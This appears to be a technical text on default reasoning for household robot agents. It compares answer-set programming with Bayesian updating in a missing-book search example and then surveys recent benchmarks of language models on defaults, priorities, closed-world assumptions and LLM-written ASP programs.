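The missing textbook example shows that an easily understood explanation can support a conclusion that is probably false. The robot has searched the main library, the auxiliary library and the office once each and found nothing. As before, each search has a one in ten chance of missing a book that is there.

The default agent reasons as in history H_e. It assumes exceptions to all three defaults and concludes that the book is in the kitchen, the only room left. The Bayesian agent multiplies the probability of each searched room by 0.1, leaves the kitchen at 0.02, and divides each result by their total, which is 0.058 + 0.030 + 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.118.

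| Room | Before the searches | After three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Main library | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Auxiliary library | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Office | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 0.17 |

If all rooms take equally long to search, the Bayesian agent would have chosen the same first three rooms as the default agent, in the same order. On the fourth search, the default agent goes to the kitchen, where it has a 0.15 chance of finding the book, but the Bayesian agent goes back to the main library, where its chance is 0.44. If that fails, the Bayesian agent tries the auxiliary library again and reaches the kitchen only on its sixth search.

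Of 100 errands, about 12 reach a third failure. In two of these the book is in the kitchen, and in the other ten the camera missed it. In those ten, the default agent also fails to find the book in the kitchen and then gives up.

When somebody asks the default agent why it is going to the kitchen, it can answer that the book was not in the other three rooms. This answer is short and names the alternatives, and each step follows from the program. But the probability that the book is in the kitchen is only 0.17, and the listener gets no warning of this because the program has no rule about missing a book during a search.

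The assistant's procedure for explaining beliefs would not produce this answer from the textbook program. The procedure looks for rules whose conclusion is the belief. The rule that puts the book in the kitchen has only two conditions, that the book is a textbook and that no default has placed it. The failed searches affect the belief through a constraint, which has no conclusion, so the procedure never reaches them. To include the searches, the designer would have to make the procedure trace constraints and assumed exceptions as well as ordinary rules.

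The Bayesian agent has to explain why it is returning to a room it has already searched. It can say that the book was 29 times as likely to be in the main library as in the kitchen, and that its camera misses one book in ten, so the main library is still nearly three times as likely. This explanation gives a cause, the unreliable camera, as well as numbers. But the agent needs to choose its words carefully. The three failures multiply the odds of the kitchen by ten, a change in log-odds of about 2.3, which is "strongly more likely" on the scale of Sevilla and colleagues. A listener could easily take this to mean that the book is probably in the kitchen.

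Suppose a colleague points out that the lens cap was on during the search of the main library. The default agent deletes that observation and solves the program again. The first default now applies, the three exceptions are no longer necessary, and the agent concludes that the book is in the main library. The Bayesian agent removes the factor of 0.1 for that search, and the probability of the main library rises to 0.91. Both agents can take back what they inferred if they have kept a record of each search. The default agent replaces one definite belief with another, while the Bayesian agent had never ruled out the main library.

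### Letting the default agent doubt its search

The default agent could also consider that it missed the book without a colleague suggesting it. To allow this, the designer changes the constraint so that a failed search rules out a room only if the search did not miss the book, and lets the solver assume a miss. As discussed earlier, such a rule leaves a tie between a miss and an exception to the first default after the first failed search.

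After the second failure there is no tie, but a solver that looks for the fewest assumptions wrongly sends the robot back to the main library. A single miss there explains both failures, whereas the office requires two exceptions. At this point the Bayesian agent assigns a probability of 0.48 to the office and only 0.28 to the main library.

The designer can prevent this by making a miss the last resort, using the weak constraints described earlier:

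```
:~ missed(P, T).   [1@2, P, T]
:~ exception(D).   [1@1, D]
```

Misses are at the higher level, so the solver minimises them first. (The letters after the level make the solver count each case separately.) The robot now searches all four rooms before it doubts any search, and then starts again from the top of the list instead of giving up. If searches are independent and take equally long, it needs 2.00 searches on average to find the book and the Bayesian agent needs 1.96, so the order is again almost enough for deciding where to go.

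But after three failures this agent still believes that the book is in the kitchen, and will say so if asked. To make it doubt its search sooner, the designer has to put misses and exceptions on the same level and decide how many exceptions count as much as one miss. Small whole numbers are enough. For example, an exception to either of the first two defaults could carry a penalty of 1, an exception to the third a penalty of 2, and a miss a penalty of 3. After three failures, the main library then has a total penalty of 3, the auxiliary library and the kitchen 4 each, and the office 5.

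With these penalties the robot makes the same first four searches as the Bayesian agent. It can also explain that it made the fourth because its camera probably missed the book. The penalties are rough probabilities in another form, since each extra point makes an explanation two or three times less likely. The designer does not need to know that the main library has a probability of 0.58, but does need some idea of how often the camera misses a book compared with how often a book is out of place.

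## Language models given rules with exceptions

In the cases so far, people wrote all the defaults and exceptions, including that textbooks are usually in the main library, that cookbooks are an exception and that authority ranks above date. The oldest complaint about agents of this kind is that there are always more rules to write. For example, the planner of Tudor and colleagues still lacked some everyday actions.

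Language models have strengthened the complaint that common sense is hard to formalise. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) argue that common sense is easier to learn from data than to formalise, and that language models do much better than logical formalisations on common-sense benchmarks. They work on combining neural networks with logic, so they have little reason to exaggerate this. They add that it has proved very hard to understand what the models have learned.

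Fu, Jauw and Sridharan replied in *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback* (2025) that writing down knowledge takes much less effort than training a purely data-driven system, and that an agent can start with incomplete rules and revise them. The first point makes the wrong comparison. Someone else has already trained the language model, and any number of designers can use it, whereas each designer has to write his own rules. The effort of writing those rules should therefore be compared with the effort of writing a prompt.

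A language model can supply the general defaults, as in the search for mugs and textbooks, but someone still has to state the local ones, perhaps in English instead of ASP. Explicit rules and a solver are still worthwhile if a language model given the rules applies them less reliably than a solver would.

### Twenty patterns of inference

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default inference, including the penguin and Nixon cases. They wrote 20 yes-or-no questions for each pattern, then repeated the patterns with invented words such as "zarpies" so that a model could not rely on knowledge of birds. The models ranged from Llama 2 and Phi-2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dating from 2024 or earlier.

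On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and GPT-4 93.5. Seven models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and three scored well below it.

Which answers count as correct depends partly on the choice of logic. One question asks whether, if adults have driving licences and Mary has none, we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "yes" as correct, and rational closure gives the same answer. But a default in Reiter's logic or in ASP works only from its condition to its conclusion, so an ASP program would infer nothing about Mary's age and would be marked wrong.

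Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent, this lowered accuracy by 11.14 points on average. In their written reasoning, some models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", required deductive proof, or rejected a default because too few cases fitted it.

The effect varied widely between models. Llama 2 Chat 70B, Llama 2 Chat 13B and Yi Chat 34B lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without these three the average drop is only about 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.3 points, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4. The result therefore applies mostly to older models and does not show that reasoning harms default inference in general.

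More worryingly, the models did poorly when they had to distinguish a default from a strict rule. Asked whether "Chuck is cute" *deductively* follows from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", they correctly answered "no" only 25 per cent of the time on average. The conclusion does not follow because Chuck may be an exception. They answered the ordinary default version correctly 80.5 per cent of the time, and the models that did best on that version tended to do worst on the deductive one. Many apparently said "yes" to both. An agent that makes this mistake reaches the right conclusion about a typical cat but does not treat that conclusion as open to withdrawal.

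### Taking a conclusion back in conversation

The 28 models had little trouble withdrawing a default conclusion when the exception was in the same question. They were told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly. In 87 per cent of cases, they correctly did not infer that Tweety flies. But an agent usually learns of the exception later, after it has committed itself.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with 900 conversations. Each begins with defaults about invented things and a hypothesis. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model has to say whether the hypothesis holds (yes, no or unknown). In the conversations about chains of defaults, it also has to say whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. An algorithm computes the correct answers. Sadhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini,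 four Gemma 4 models, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen3-32B, which they ran with and without extended reasoning.

They compared how well each model handled facts that supported its current answer and facts that defeated it. On chains of defaults, GPT-5.1 was right about 97 per cent of the time when the new fact supported its "yes", but only 3.5 per cent of the time when the fact defeated it, so it almost never took a conclusion back. For Qwen3-32B, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of fact was 67 points without extended reasoning and less than one point with it. Since the model was the same, the reasoning probably made the difference.

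Even with reasoning, however, GPT-5-mini revised its answer correctly only 20 per cent of the time, although it recognised 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis. The rules made these facts decisive, whereas in everyday English a weakened conclusion may still be likely. A household agent with this fault could acknowledge that new information counted against its plan and still carry on with it.

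The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the hypothesis, Gemma-4-31B's success rate in recognising defeating facts fell from 97 to 26 per cent. An ASP solver gives the same answer whichever question comes first.

The models did better with hierarchies of classes, like birds and penguins. GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5-mini's almost disappeared. Sadhu and colleagues suspect the difference arises partly because the conversations about defaults include claims from sources of different reliability, where a higher-ranked source overrides a lower-ranked one. They do not score those conflicts separately, so their results do not show how much priorities contributed to the difference.

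### Ranked rules that conflict

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests priorities directly, with 1,440 problems about ranked rules and premises in formal notation. In half the problems, an argument is judged by its weakest link, and in the other half by its last link. These are the two methods that produced different orders for the corporal about the window. In six of the twelve tasks, the model analyses a set of arguments, for example by working out which claims survive. In the other six, it has to change the rules or the ranking, for example to make a particular claim win. A reasoning engine checks the answers, and a problem counts as solved only if the whole answer is right.

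Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results, each at the model's best setting:

| Model | Solved (%) | Last link (%) | Weakest link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
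| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |

The weakest-link rule may be harder because the model must track every step in an argument instead of only the last. But the two halves contain different problems, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rule. Deveci and colleagues therefore gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 60 weakest-link problems with the last-link rule instead, and its score rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. Switching 60 last-link problems to the weakest-link rule lowered its score from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance.

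Many of the failures were near misses. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to give the status of several claims, it scored 89.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got everything right in only 34.2 per cent of the problems. This resembles the example of the twenty library books, where each belief was probable but they were unlikely to all be true. The errors were not independent, though, but clustered in particular problems, so the models got more problems completely right than multiplying the separate success rates would predict.

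More reasoning generally helped, unlike in the 2025 tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 61.5 per cent of the problems at low effort and 82.4 per cent at high effort. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on fresh problems, using the engine's verdicts as rewards, and its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. It improved much more at changing a set of arguments (24.4 to 80.0 per cent) than at analysing one (16.4 to 26.6 per cent).

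The strongest models of late 2026 may score higher than these. Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. The low scores of older models are also a poor guide to what a new one can do, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved more than twice as many problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Facts nobody mentioned

An agent also has to know how to treat a fact missing from its records. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this with 320 short cases. In one, a rule allows a software service to go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The question is whether F may go into production.

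Each case comes in three versions with the same facts and rules. In the first, the record may be incomplete, so the answer is "unknown". In the second, the record is complete, so the answer is "false". In the third, the record is complete only for certain listed properties, so the model has to check whether the property in question is on the list. The instructions state all this. A designer using ASP would add the closed world assumption only for the properties whose record is complete.

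The correct answer changes between versions in 192 of the cases, and Belardinelli and colleagues count such a case as solved only if a model gets all three versions right. This scoring is useful because a program that ignored the instructions and always made the same assumption about missing facts would answer 70 per cent of all 960 questions correctly but solve none of these cases.

| Model | All questions (%) | Cases where the answer changes (%) |
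|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick's score shows that a language model can do the task and that the questions are clear. The other five models had the most trouble with the third version. When a property was on the list and the correct answer was "false", DeepSeek V4 Pro got it right only 62 per cent of the time. Its mistakes were usually answers of "unknown". It made no mistakes when the property was not on the list.

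Answering "unknown" too often is safer than treating an unknown fact as false. When Belardinelli and colleagues turned the answers into actions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22 per cent of the cases where a missing fact should have led it to refuse. That wastes time but does not release unapproved software. Treating an unknown fact as false can send the school bus across the railway line in fog. In a test with one complete source and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash made this error in about 30 per cent of the relevant cases, taking a fact's absence from the partial source as proof that it was false.

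### Letting the model write the program

A language model does not have to apply the rules itself. It can translate them into ASP and leave the reasoning to a solver, which also relieves the designer of most of the writing. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, describe a system that does this in a loop:

1. The model receives a problem in English, general instructions and a short guide to ASP, with no worked examples of the task.
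2. It writes a program, and the solver Clingo runs it.
3. The model reads the output, which may be a list of answer sets, a report that there are none, or an error message.
4. It either accepts the result or rewrites the program, and the loop continues until it accepts or runs out of attempts.

Ishay and Lee tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. Two of their benchmarks concern defaults. MultiLogicNMR contains rules that support several answer sets and asks either what holds in all of them (cautious reasoning) or what holds in at least one (bold reasoning). BoardgameQA contains conflicting statements and says which of them take precedence. The averages over the five models were:

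| Benchmark | Model alone (%) | Model with ASP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, cautious | 59.0 | 90.5 |
| MultiLogicNMR, bold | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7 | 82.4 |

Ishay and Lee attribute the solver's large benefit on one benchmark, and its lack of benefit on the other, to whether the rules leave more than one possible outcome. Reasoning cautiously about Nixon requires finding both extensions and comparing them. With more rules there are more combinations, and missing one can make the answer wrong. A solver is built to list them all, whereas a language model has to keep the alternatives apart while writing its answer one word at a time. If the text specifies which rule wins, as in the ship case once the federal act has priority, only one outcome is left and the model can work it out step by step. Ishay and Lee add that the models may have seen BoardgameQA in training, because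 it dates from 2023.

The BoardgameQA average also combines two opposite results. The four models trained to reason improved from 88.0 to 92.0 per cent, while DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 71.3 to 44.0. A model that writes poor programs loses more accuracy in translation than it gains from the solver. There was also little left to gain, since Deveci and colleagues later found that Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.8 per cent on BoardgameQA without a solver.

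To find out whether any solver would work, Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment with SMT, a family of solvers based on classical logic, and without the guide to ASP. SMT did better on most of the planning and logic puzzles. But the choice of a language with default negation mattered a great deal on MultiLogicNMR, where ASP scored 92.9 per cent for cautious reasoning and 84.3 for bold, while SMT scored 35.8 and 35.0, little better than guessing among three answers. The models using SMT answered "unknown" to nearly all the cautious questions, like the robot that cannot establish that a book is not on loan and so concludes nothing.

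Ishay and Lee regard revision as the main reason for the improvement. It raised the average score over all their benchmarks, including Sudoku variants and planning problems, from 54.6 per cent with the first program to 78.0 per cent. Revision explains less of the improvement on the default problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 42.3 per cent of the cautious questions correctly on its own and 98.0 per cent with its first program, so revision could add almost nothing. But revision raised o4-mini's score from 58.0 to 95.8 per cent.

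Revision is good at removing errors that the solver can detect. On the logic puzzles and Sudoku variants, the number of final programs that did not run fell from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because some of the repaired programs had other mistakes. The model has to find those mistakes itself, and it often doesn't. Five per cent of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

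The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the program, so someone still has to check that the program matches the text. If the model confuses the two kinds of negation in the school bus rule, the program runs without an error message and gives the right answer on every clear day. A person can at least find the mistake by reading one line, but not if the rule exists only in a model's weights.

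*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar translation to long legal and medical guidelines. A language model selects the relevant passages and turns them into a program of facts, default rules and overriding rules for a reasoner called ErgoAI. The model then uses the program and the reasoner's answers to judge a hypothesis. On questions about rules with exceptions, this method scored up to 5.5 points higher than the best competing method.

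Their system discards any rule that ErgoAI cannot compile, which is riskier with defaults than with classical logic. Removing a rule from a classical program can only remove conclusions, but removing one from a program with defaults can also add false conclusions. For example, if the system discards the rule "this drug is not for pregnant patients", the general recommendation will apply to pregnant patients too. The system would be safer if it stopped and asked for a correction whenever an exception failed to compile.

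### A model that guesses the next task

In Fu and colleagues' system, by contrast, people write the rules about rooms, objects and actions, and the language model, GPT-4o, only predicts which task the user will want next. An ASP program then plans the current task and the predicted one together. The household assistant described earlier uses a language model in much the same way.

In one example, the user asks for a robotics book. The agent simulates a plan for fetching it, notes which objects the plan affects, and finds in its records that this user often turns on a table lamp when reading. It passes all this to GPT-4o, which predicts that the user will want the lamp on. The user has a moment to object before the solver produces one plan for both tasks. If GPT-4o's output includes something that is not in the house, the agent looks for the nearest equivalent, such as cereal for cornflakes.

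Fu and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome, with 36 objects, four rooms and 11 kinds of action. Five people each arranged household tasks into 20 sequences of ten, which gave the agent 1,000 tasks. The first experiment compared the full system with three simpler ones:

| System | Task predicted correctly (%) | Correct at the first attempt (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o predicts and plans | 13.8 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
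| GPT-4o predicts, ASP plans | 14.8 | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| The same, with corrections from the agent's knowledge | 76.0 | 8.1 | 75.7 |
| Full system, with context and more human feedback | 92.9 | 21.6 | 92.8 |

ASP planning alone made little difference here, because even a good plan does not help if it is for the wrong task. The big improvement came from correcting GPT-4o's predictions to fit the house. The last two systems could also ask a person for help when other corrections failed, so their scores do not measure the model alone. Even in the full system, nearly four out of five first guesses were wrong.

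A second experiment gives better evidence for the rules, because Fu and colleagues told every system what the next task was. GPT-4o completed 64.5 per cent of the tasks when it planned them one at a time. ASP completed 96.5 per cent when it planned one at a time and 98.5 per cent when it planned the current and next tasks together. On the tasks all three methods completed, planning ahead reduced the total number of actions from 761 to 659. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably plan better.

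The experiment also gives some idea of how much work the rules require. People had to describe the 11 kinds of action and write a formal goal for each of 200 tasks. This is manageable for one simulated house, and much of the work would apply to another house. The models tested by Ishay and Lee could draft goals like these from the English descriptions, leaving the designer to check them.
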